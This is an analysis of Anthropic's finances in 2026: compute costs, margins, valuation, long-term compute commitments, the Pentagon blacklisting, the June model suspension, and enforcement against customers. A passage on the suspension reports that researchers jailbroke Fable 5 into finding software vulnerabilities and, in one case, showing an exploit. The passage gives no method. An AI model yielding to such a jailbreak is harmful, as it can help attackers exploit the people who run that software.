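| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
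|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.73 billion | $11.56 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Compute and infrastructure expense | $3.39 billion | $5.56 billion | $9.86 billion |
| Compute per dollar of revenue | 72 cents | 48 cents | 58 cents |
| Share of revenue left after all compute | 28% | 52% | 42% |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.67 billion | $0.97 billion | −$0.57 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% |

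Anthropic's compute costs fell quickly relative to revenue until the summer of 2026. The company spent $2.51 on compute per dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, according to *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"* (Parekh, 2026), and nearly $1.50 in the fourth quarter, based on figures in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). Anthropic also tracks revenue divided by compute spending, which it calls compute efficiency. That ratio reached 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and fell to 1.72 in the third.

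Analysts at SemiAnalysis credit the long improvement to newer chips, better software and more capable models. 许 reports their estimate that Anthropic's inference revenue per megawatt of computing capacity rose from about $16 million to more than $60 million in a year. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. Jordan Nanos, one of the analysts, thinks that a company that writes good software for all these chips benefits soonest when new hardware arrives.

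Anthropic's second quarter went much better than expected. The compute ratio was 48 cents instead of the projected 56. Anthropic had projected an operating profit of $559 million before stock-based pay, which PitchBook warned might become a loss once that pay was included. Instead, Anthropic made $974 million after stock-based pay, and about $2.2 billion on its adjusted measure.

The trend reversed in the third quarter. Anthropic's compute spending rose by 32 cents for each additional dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third.

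The change surprised some optimists. On October 27, six days before Anthropic published its third-quarter results, Joey Brookhart of SemiAnalysis praised the company's incremental operating margin of 40%, meaning that 40 cents of each additional dollar of revenue became operating profit. That fairly described the second quarter, when revenue rose by $6.8 billion and the operating result improved by $2.6 billion. In the third quarter, revenue rose by another $5.4 billion, but the operating result worsened by $1.5 billion.

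Brookhart and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had forecast in July that third-quarter profit would exceed $1 billion. 吕 gives the forecast margin as about 6%, which implies revenue of roughly $17 billion, so the sales forecast was almost exactly right. The operating profit forecast was wrong, but the quarter included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for Anthropic's program to match employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

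The adjusted margin excludes the donation charges and still fell from 19% to 15%, so those charges can't fully explain the decline. Adjusted profit rose slightly, to about $2.5 billion. The adjusted margin in the filing was also higher than the 11% in the preview investors had received in October, according to Mowshowitz.

### Short-term compute

Anthropic blames the lower adjusted margin primarily on the $5.0 billion of compute it bought under short-term commitments, which was about half of its compute expense for the quarter. It says this compute was significantly more expensive than long-term capacity but doesn't appear to say by how much.

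It is possible to work out how large the premium would have to be to explain the results. Suppose short-term compute costs a fraction *p* more than the same capacity under a long-term contract. The extra cost in the third quarter was then

$5.0 billion × *p* ÷ (1 + *p*)

At a premium of 13%, the extra cost is $567 million, the size of the operating loss. At about 50%, it is $1.7 billion, enough to explain the whole rise from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. "Significantly more" presumably means more than 13%, so Anthropic would probably have avoided an operating loss if it had bought all its compute at long-term prices. It would also have avoided a loss without the donation charges.

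Price cuts made the ratio slightly worse. Adding back the $600 million that Anthropic lost to lower prices and discounts reduces it from 58 cents to 56. Some of the remaining increase may have come from capacity that arrived before Anthropic had enough customers to fill it, or that it used for research. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a passage from the filing in which Anthropic describes its underlying efficiency gains as "partially offset" by the new compute. This understates the effect of the new compute, which must have more than offset the gains because the ratio got worse.

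Much of the short-term compute probably came from SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centers and the rival AI developer xAI. Anthropic doesn't name its supplier, but SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", and Bloomberg reported on October 29 that the customer was Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors note that the two amounts match but don't treat this as proof. Either company can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice after their initial periods, which would explain why Anthropic might classify them as short-term.

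Anthropic plans to replace this compute with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated data centers open. If it succeeds, the third quarter's ratio will have been unusually bad. But the plan depends on the data centers opening on time. If demand again grows faster than expected, Anthropic will have to return to the short-term market.

### How the third quarter tested PitchBook's view

PitchBook had called the third quarter "the real test" because Anthropic had been paying SpaceX a discounted price while the capacity came online, and the full price of $1.25 billion a month was due to start in July. Rolfes wrote that if compute costs kept falling relative to revenue, the improvement was structural, and if they rose, the second quarter had been a "timing artifact."

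The ratio rose, so Anthropic failed the test as he had set it. But the 10-cent rise reversed less than half of the 23-cent improvement between the first and second quarters. Rolfes had allowed for something like this when he argued that even if half of the improvement came from the SpaceX discount, the rest would last. The third quarter's 58 cents was only slightly worse than the 56 cents he had used for the second quarter when he called Anthropic the highest-quality AI company approaching the stock market. The result therefore weakens forecasts extrapolated from the actual second-quarter figure of 48 cents much more than it weakens PitchBook's original case.

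### What the $965 billion valuation required

PitchBook also calculated how much free cash flow Anthropic would need to be worth the $965 billion that investors had valued it at in May. Free cash flow is the cash a company has left after paying for its operations, taxes and equipment. Rolfes assumed that investors want a return of 12% a year and that cash flow grows by 3% a year in the long run. He concluded that Anthropic would need free cash flow of $120 billion to $135 billion in 2030.

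The standard formula for a steadily growing cash flow roughly reproduces this. If *F* is free cash flow in 2030, the company's value in mid-2026 is

*F* ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) ÷ 1.12^3.5

With *F* at $120 billion the formula gives about $897 billion, and with *F* at $135 billion about $1,009 billion.

Rolfes then assumed that a company with a gross margin of 40% to 50% could eventually turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow. Dividing $120 billion by 35% gives $343 billion, and dividing $135 billion by 30% gives $450 billion, which is how he got his range of $345 billion to $450 billion for 2030 revenue.

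| PitchBook scenario, June 2026 | Gross margin | Revenue in 2030 | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | under 35% | $150–200 billion | $180–290 billion |
| Base | 40–50% | $250–350 billion | $550–875 billion |
| Path implied by the May valuation | 40–50% | $345–450 billion | $965 billion |
| Bull | 55% or more | $400–500 billion | $1.15–1.65 trillion |

PitchBook's own base case was therefore worth less than investors had just paid.

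The gross margins in this table make sense only as margins after all compute, including training, whatever PitchBook called them. PitchBook's scenarios leave only 10 to 15 cents of each dollar between gross profit and free cash flow. That has to cover staff, sales, taxes and equipment, and is too little to pay for training as well. The 85% inference margin leaves out training, so it can't be compared with the table's margins and doesn't show that Anthropic is far beyond the bull case.

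On that measure, Anthropic's margin was 43% over the first nine months of 2026, inside the 40% to 50% range that the valuation required. In the third quarter it was 42%, just above the 40% at which PitchBook thought the valuation would start to fail.

Costs other than compute look like a harder problem. They were about 45% of revenue in the third quarter. On Anthropic's adjusted measure they were about 27%, down from 41% in the first quarter and 33% in the second. They are falling quickly, but PitchBook's path requires them to fall to half that level or less, with taxes and equipment included. PitchBook expected its gross margin assumption to fail first, but so far that assumption has held up better than the one about all other costs.

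Anthropic now needs slower growth to reach the required revenue range by the middle of 2030. From PitchBook's starting point of $50 billion, it had to grow by 62% to 73% a year. From October's run rate of $81 billion, it has to grow by 48% to 60% a year. If it first meets its own forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion for 2028, it would then need growth of about 33% to 52% a year. But the November listing valued Anthropic above $965 billion, so its new shareholders need revenue above that range, better margins, or both.

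### Why the net loss was $23.3 billion

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 40 times its operating loss. Of that net loss, $21.9 billion came from changes in the value of convertible notes and similar financing instruments, according to Sacra.

A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can convert the loan into 10 shares. When the shares are worth $10 each, the note is worth about $100. If the share price rises to $25, the investor can swap the note for shares worth $250, so the note is worth at least that much. A company that carries such notes at their current value must record a debt of $250 and report the $150 increase as a loss, even though it has paid no money.

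Investors valued Anthropic much more highly in 2026, which raised the value of its notes and increased its reported loss. Revaluations of this kind accounted for $72.4 billion of its $80.7 billion net loss in the first half. Parekh attributes another $8.8 billion of first-half expense to accounting for agreements to sell notes.

The loss reflects a real cost to existing shareholders. In the example, the investor gets $250 worth of shares for $100, so everyone else owns a smaller part of the company than if the $100 had bought shares at the later price. Anthropic doesn't need revenue to pay for that. Mowshowitz regards the notes as effectively converted already.

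Without the revaluation, the third-quarter net loss of $23.3 billion would have been about $1.4 billion, made up of the $567 million operating loss and about $0.8 billion of other items. Cash flow was more favorable, with Anthropic's operations bringing in $6.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $3.9 billion in the first half and about $2.7 billion in the third quarter.

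## Long-term spending commitments on computing

By November 10, 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase contracts and leases worth $900.9 billion, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). That is about 11 years of revenue at October's run rate, but only $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 30, which Anthropic could pay even if its sales stopped growing. Payments from late 2027 to 2030 will be harder to cover, because they average about $117 billion a year.

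### Why Anthropic buys capacity before it needs it

Anthropic typically contracts for computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). It therefore has to guess demand for Claude a year or more ahead. Over 15 months, sales would roughly double if they grew 5% a month and quadruple if they grew 10%.

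Suppose a company has $100 million in annual revenue and spends $50 million of it on compute. If it orders four times as much capacity but its sales only double, its revenue and its compute bill will both be $200 million, leaving nothing to pay its staff. If it orders only twice as much and demand quadruples, it has to turn away half the business or rent computers at short notice for a higher price, as Anthropic did in the third quarter.

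At the DealBook Summit in December 2025, Dario Amodei described the risk that a company will lose customers if it orders too little computing capacity, or can go bankrupt if it orders too much. He said Anthropic plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile, in which growth is so slow that the company thinks there is only about a one in ten chance of doing worse.

So far, Anthropic has mostly committed to too little computing. It says in its S-1 that demand has consistently exceeded its capacity and that it has underestimated its needs before, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Because most of its compute goes to research, it can move some chips to customers when demand is high. It can move them back when demand is low, but doing so doesn't lower its bill.

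### The main contracts

Anthropic's commitments to its four largest suppliers of ready-to-use computing capacity, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, total up to $396.7 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) is the source for the Google, Amazon and Microsoft terms, and *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) is the source for the SpaceX terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Exit terms |
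|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 into 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice, from January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other |
| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic can cancel only over a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix; it also pays for any shortfall |
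| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel over a breach by Microsoft, or cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered |

SpaceX is the most expensive of the four per year. In May, Willison (2026) quoted SpaceX's listing document, which said Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 and that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Over the full term, the payments would have totaled about $45 billion. The companies have since expanded the deal, and Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, in December. At that rate, SpaceX costs about $37 billion a year, more than the combined Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums, which average $34 billion a year.

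The 90-day clause protects SpaceX as well as Anthropic. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote in May that his company had asked for the short term. SpaceX also told the SEC that it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models. Anthropic could therefore lose a large part of its compute in the spring of 2027 if SpaceX, a competitor, wants it back.

Press reports had put the Google deal at $200 billion over five years from 2027. In its filings, Anthropic instead divides the deal into the $121.3 billion minimum and another $125 billion to $150 billion that it expects to pay Google between 2028 and 2031 for TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs. Anthropic leaves this second amount out of its table of obligations because the contract sets no fixed price. The minimum rose from $114.5 billion in the October S-1, as Rijo noted.

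Anthropic agreed in April to buy more than $100 billion of cloud services from Amazon over ten years. The deal gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, according to InterCapital. Five gigawatts is about the output of five large nuclear reactors. Microsoft's contract began only in November 2026, and Microsoft had already told investors that some of the chips it rents from other companies would arrive late.

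Anthropic's deals with smaller suppliers also involve large sums. In October, Parekh listed up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, which specialize in renting out AI chips. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, mentions a CoreWeave deal reported at $6.8 billion and a 20-year lease of about 401 megawatts at a Kentucky site owned by TeraWulf.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic is also setting up data centers for its own use, a program it calls Anthropic Direct. It leases the chips itself and puts them in buildings run by other companies, the first of which opened in 2026. Anthropic expects this to cost less over time than buying finished capacity from cloud companies, and to make it less dependent on suppliers that compete with it.

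The main attraction is that Anthropic can reserve buildings and power early and order most of the chips later, when it has a better idea of demand. Global Data Center Hub points out that a building leased now can take whichever chips are available when it is finished. Anthropic also avoids paying the construction costs up front. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its leases that had not yet started totaled $321.4 billion on June 30.

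*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts rent under the five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. Much of the hardware comes through Broadcom, which helps Google design its TPUs. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent. This gives Anthropic more time to pay, but the debt normally carries 9% interest, which Broadcom adds to the balance every quarter. At that rate, $100 of unpaid rent would grow to $156 in five years.

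Outside lenders supply much of the rest. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces nearly $50 billion of this borrowing. In the largest deal, a company created for the purpose raised $34.5 billion to buy more than a gigawatt of TPUs and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, they can sell the chips, and Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss. Five other projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build data centers, with Google partly guaranteeing the rent.

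Anthropic's commitments for buildings and power last much longer than those for chips. Some of its power and data center contracts run for 20 years, with prices that rise every year and no cap on the fuel costs it has to cover. Chip leases last five years, so Anthropic will have to fill those buildings with several generations of hardware or pay for space it doesn't need.

### How the total reached $900 billion

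Anthropic left the total of its computing commitments blank in its October S-1, and commentators gave very different figures. In Fortune, Tully gave $441 billion in a headline, Forlini gave $542 billion to $567 billion, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gave as much as $750 billion. Mowshowitz estimated roughly $800 billion.

Forlini and Kahn counted different things. Forlini's range includes the unpriced Google chips, which Anthropic excludes from its own total. Kahn started with at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and added chip leases. Global Data Center Hub warned that the categories in the S-1 overlap, so adding them up would count some contracts twice.

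The November 2 amendment gave the first official total, $895.4 billion, and the November 10 amendment raised it to $900.9 billion. Both totals include contracts signed after September 30 and leases that haven't started. They exclude another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under contracts without fixed prices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The unpriced Google chips probably make up most of that. If Anthropic buys everything it has described, it will spend about $1.05 trillion to $1.08 trillion.

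### What Anthropic can cancel

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that can be terminated or that depend on conditions not yet met. The other $682 billion, or 76%, is in contracts that cannot be terminated and do not depend on unmet conditions. Some of these are "take-or-pay" contracts, meaning Anthropic pays for the capacity whether or not it uses it.

Anthropic can't decide on its own to save the $213.8 billion, because many of the conditions depend on its suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors report that $34.9 billion of the Lambda commitment ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on a facility, and that Nscale has promised only its best efforts to find financing. The deal with the chipmaker AMD also depends on pricing and financing terms. If these suppliers don't meet the conditions, Anthropic keeps its money but doesn't get the computers, and this could easily happen when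 it needs them most.

The $213.8 billion doesn't seem to include the SpaceX agreements, because only $4.3 billion of it is due by September 2027, and SpaceX would charge about $12 billion for June through September alone if both agreements continued. Anthropic therefore has more freedom to cut its spending than the $213.8 billion suggests, unless the official total already leaves out SpaceX's later fees.

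### Payments by year

Half of the commitments fall due after 2030. The table uses the November 10 figures, with the second and third rows calculated by subtraction.

| Period | Payments due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $449.3 billion | $30 billion |

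Annual figures are available for only some of the contracts. Cape Fear Advisors, citing the amended S-1, puts payments for longer-term commitments at $5.2 billion in the last quarter of 2026, $29.2 billion in 2027 and $44.4 billion in 2028. These figures are far below the total because they exclude leases that haven't started and contracts signed after September, but they suggest that payments will keep rising through 2028. The payments behind the later average of $30 billion a year are also uneven, since Google's and Microsoft's contracts end in 2033 and Amazon's in 2036.

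### Comparing the commitments with revenue

The $895.4 billion in commitments equals nearly 14 years of revenue at July's run rate of $65 billion, or 11 years at October's $81 billion. Both ratios compare up to 19 years of payments with one year of sales, so they can exaggerate the burden. Someone who earns $100,000 a year and signs a 20-year lease at $3,000 a month has committed more than seven years' income, but the rent takes only 36% of each year's pay.

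One year's payments are a fairer comparison. The $70.7 billion due by September 2027 is 109% of July's run rate and 87% of October's. It is also twice the $35.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the twelve months to September 2026, though that compares next year's payments with revenue from a year when the business was much smaller.

The bill could be higher than the official figure. Cape Fear Advisors assigns about $45.8 billion of the first year's payments to longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to conditional ones. That leaves roughly $20 billion, about what Anthropic would owe SpaceX if both of their agreements ended as early as possible, in April and May 2027. If the official figure assumes an early exit, keeping SpaceX's capacity all year would raise the total to about $86 billion.

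How heavy either bill is depends on growth. The revenue figures below start from October's run rate and assume a constant monthly growth rate.

| Monthly growth after October | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion as a share of revenue | $86 billion as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $81 billion | 87% | 106% |
| 4.5% | $104 billion | 68% | 82% |
| 10% | $144 billion | 49% | 60% |

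Compute costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic's sales would have to grow about 7% a month to keep the lower bill at that share, which is close to their average pace from July to October. If sales grew 4.5% a month, as they did in August and September, margins would shrink. These percentages are approximate because payments in any one year don't exactly match the expenses recorded in the accounts.

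### Cash and how long it would last

Anthropic had $146.6 billion of liquidity on September 30, according to Nolan. About $132 billion was cash and short-term investments, and the rest was unused credit. That is enough to cover the first year's payments twice, without any money from the IPO. Nearly all of the liquidity came from investors. Mowshowitz calculated that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

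Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, after it had paid its running costs, including compute. Because current compute spending is already deducted, this cash is better compared with the increase in the compute bill than with the full $70.7 billion. Third-quarter compute expense works out to about $39 billion a year, so Anthropic has to find roughly $31 billion more.

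The commitments could exhaust Anthropic's liquidity if its sales stop growing. A simple stress test assumes that Anthropic buys no compute beyond its commitments, raises no more money, and keeps its other costs at the third quarter's pace, which was about $18.5 billion a year on its adjusted measure. If sales stay at October's $81 billion a year, Anthropic runs short by about $8 billion in the first year and $55 billion a year after that, and its liquidity lasts until the spring of 2030. If sales fall by half and stay there, its liquidity runs out in the autumn of 2028.

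To break even from late 2027 to 2030, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $136 billion a year. Revenue would have to grow only 1.7% a month to reach that level by May 2029, the middle of the period. Including the unpriced Google chips raises the required revenue to roughly $170 billion a year and the monthly growth rate to 2.4%. Anthropic's own forecast for 2028, $190 billion to $200 billion, exceeds both revenue requirements. However, these requirements are minimums, because other costs would rise with sales.

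### The case that the commitments are prudent

Even in the slow months of August and September, Anthropic grew faster than the 1.7% a month it needs. The ratio of commitments to run rate that looks alarming now was about the same at the end of 2025, when Anthropic's purchase commitments and unstarted leases came to at most $105 billion, or nearly 12 years of revenue at December's run rate. Ten months later, its run rate was nine times as high.

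Long-term contracts are also the obvious way for Anthropic to avoid another quarter of expensive short-term compute. Buying from several suppliers gives it some protection if one of them delivers late. Rolfes made this point in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, arguing that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller AI company.

Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI companies' compute. Lenders had arranged much of the money for Anthropic's chips and buildings before its revenue jumped in the spring. But this is weaker evidence of their confidence in Anthropic than the $50 billion suggests, because Broadcom and Google guaranteed much of the debt. Lenders put up only $4.5 billion of the chip loan without Broadcom's guarantee, and they charged 8.5% interest on that part, compared with 5.75% on most of the rest. The rate is higher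 partly because the unguaranteed lenders are also repaid last.

### The case that they are dangerous

Anthropic's past growth is a poor guide to how it would fare in a slump. Kahn points out that customers can leave much faster than Anthropic can get out of its computing commitments. Anthropic warns in the S-1 that it must increase revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

Lower prices could hurt Anthropic even if its customers stay. If competition halved the price of Claude and usage stayed the same, Anthropic would need just as many chips but would have half the revenue to pay for them. Its long-term contracts could also become a disadvantage if computing gets cheaper, because rivals that waited could then buy the same capacity for less.

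Anthropic might be able to transfer spare computing capacity to other companies if its contracts allow it. That would work well if only Anthropic were struggling, but if demand for AI fell across the industry, other companies would also have idle chips and Anthropic would get little for its own. The suppliers that guarantee its debts would come under financial pressure at the same time, as would companies still trying to borrow money to build its data centers.

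Anthropic could also run short of computing capacity. SpaceX could withdraw its capacity by the end of May 2027, while nearly all the payments for conditional capacity come after September 2027. In late October, Musk wrote that debt markets had almost closed to companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. He has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX competes with those companies to rent out chips. But if he is right, some of Anthropic's replacement capacity will arrive late or not at all.

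Both dangers would shrink if customers made longer commitments, and Anthropic now offers discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with minimum payments. But as of September 30, it had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. That would cover only about a fifth of the compute payments due over the following year.

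## Government orders and safety decisions that affect revenue

Anthropic can also lose sales for reasons largely unrelated to price or competition. In 2026 the US government twice restricted the use of Claude, and Anthropic delayed its next model and cut off customers who broke its rules. Revenue from those customers is the largest amount with a firm estimate, at about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion in the first nine months of the year. Anthropic says its dispute with the Defense Department has also cost it billions, but the losses its executives itemized are much smaller.

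### The Defense Department dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The contract prohibited using Claude for autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to accept, and the company refused on February 26, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which takes its dates from the appeals court's opinion.

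Accounts date the blacklisting differently because it happened in stages. On February 27, Hegseth announced a ban and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a product from its systems on security grounds. On March 6, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

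Anthropic sued in March, and three of its executives told the court what the ban could cost. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation* lists the several kinds of figures they gave.

| What was at risk | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Work for the Defense Department | hundreds of millions of dollars | forecast 2026 revenue |
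| Existing and expected Defense Department contracts | more than $150 million | annual recurring revenue |
| All public sector customers | more than $500 million | expected annual recurring revenue in 2026 |
| A partner's project for the Food and Drug Administration | more than $100 million | sales Anthropic had hoped for |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | about $180 million | deals not yet signed |
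| The whole company | "multiple billions" | forecast 2026 revenue |

The range is so wide because nobody knew how far the ban reached. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reported that Hegseth had told the Pentagon to bar contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. In a court declaration reproduced in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, called that description mistaken. He estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk if customers thought the ban covered only work for the Pentagon. If they feared that any dealings with Anthropic could make them lose government contracts, the company might lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors. His "multiple billions" estimate is weighted by how likely each kind of customer was to take the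 broader view.

By September, Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions. That is hard to verify, and a company suing over a ban has reason to emphasize the damage. The specific commercial losses in the March filings total about $300 million: the two larger items in the table, a $15 million contract that was paused, and a $10 million contract that a financial technology customer halved. Most of that was business Anthropic had hoped to win. More than 100 business customers had also told the company they were worried about the ban, and some may have quietly spent less.

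Anthropic kept growing despite the ban. Its run rate more than doubled between February 12 and April 6, a period that includes the designation. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but a loss of $3 billion, for example, would equal 9% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

### Where the court case stands

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. It won in one and lost in the other, which is why headlines about the outcome differ.

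On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation," Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order barring contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the department's argument that an AI model with too many restrictions might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic said it was considering options including a review by the full appeals court, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

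Together, the rulings leave Anthropic close to Rao's narrow case. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but contractors can use Claude elsewhere and other agencies can buy it. If both rulings stand, Anthropic will probably continue to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in revenue. Any loss below $650 million would be under 1% of July's $65 billion run rate. Much of the Pentagon business had already gone by June, when the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

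### The June suspension of Fable and Mythos

The second government order affected far more customers but lasted less than three weeks. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful generally available model, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of cybersecurity partners. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using the two models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company disabled both models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. Its other models stayed on sale.

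The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors and resellers. They had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, show how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic later tested older and rival models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities. If those tests are right, a minor flaw led to the withdrawal of the company's best product.

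On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 US companies and agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the cost of the suspension, but a rough calculation suggests it was small. Judging by its run rates in May and July, the company was taking in about $150 million a day in revenue in late June. If the two models would have brought in 10% of that, a share assumed here for illustration, they would have earned about $285 million over the 19 days. Fable's output cost $50 per million tokens, twice the price of output from Opus, the next model down. If customers had moved all of this work to Opus, Anthropic would have lost about half of the $285 million, or a little over 1% of its second-quarter revenue.

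Investors had more reason to worry about a repeat. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026), by a company that produces forecasts, kept its median estimate for Anthropic's run rate in May 2027 at $93 billion after the order. It changed its pessimistic cases instead:

| FutureSearch forecast | Before the order | During the suspension |
|---|---|---|
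| Median run rate, May 2027 | $93 billion | $93 billion |
| Low estimate of market value 90 days after listing | $750 billion | $627 billion |
| Chance of listing before May 21, 2027 | about 88% | about 78% |

After the government lifted the order, the low estimate of Anthropic's market value recovered to about $720 billion. FutureSearch argued that some of the damage would last because investors now knew the government could switch off Anthropic's best model. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, thought foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. A six-month order would cost Anthropic far more than the nineteen-day order did.

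Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models so that officials could test them before a broad release. This makes a sudden ban less likely but could delay sales if the tests find problems.

### Customers who break the rules

An estimated 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to have broken its rules. Much of this revenue seems to have come from distillation. The same share of July's run rate would be $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion, though July's share could be lower because Anthropic was tightening its restrictions that quarter.

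Anthropic warns in its S-1 that stricter enforcement could slow revenue growth, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reported on the day of the filing. The effect on profit could be larger. At an inference margin of 85%, the rule-breakers' payments exceeded the cost of serving them by about $1.4 billion to $2.0 billion. Without those customers, Anthropic's adjusted operating profit of about $4.1 billion for the nine months might have been a third to a half lower.

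That is close to a worst case. When Anthropic is short of computing capacity, as it was for much of 2026, it can sell the capacity freed by the bans to other customers. Stopping distillation also protects future sales, because a rival that trains on Claude's answers can offer a similar model without paying the full cost of developing one. Anthropic would probably restrict distillation even if it cared only about profit.

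Enforcement also costs Anthropic some legitimate business. It screens requests to Fable with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block potentially dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it used a wider safety margin for Fable than for any earlier model. In more than 99% of cases, the classifier it added to end the June suspension stops the jailbreak that Amazon found, but it also flags ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic sends those flagged requests to Opus 4.8, which is weaker and cheaper than the model the customer chose.

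Anthropic also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers." A bank or hospital with strict rules about its records may be unable to accept it. Safeguards also take up staff time, and in the month before Fable's launch, Anthropic moved people from other teams to double the number working on them. The 5% to 7% figure includes none of these costs because it counts only money that rule-breakers paid.

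### The November delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model. The delay pauses pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, for at least six weeks, from November to January. It is meant to give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and protect its weights from theft. No safety or security incident prompted the delay, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve.

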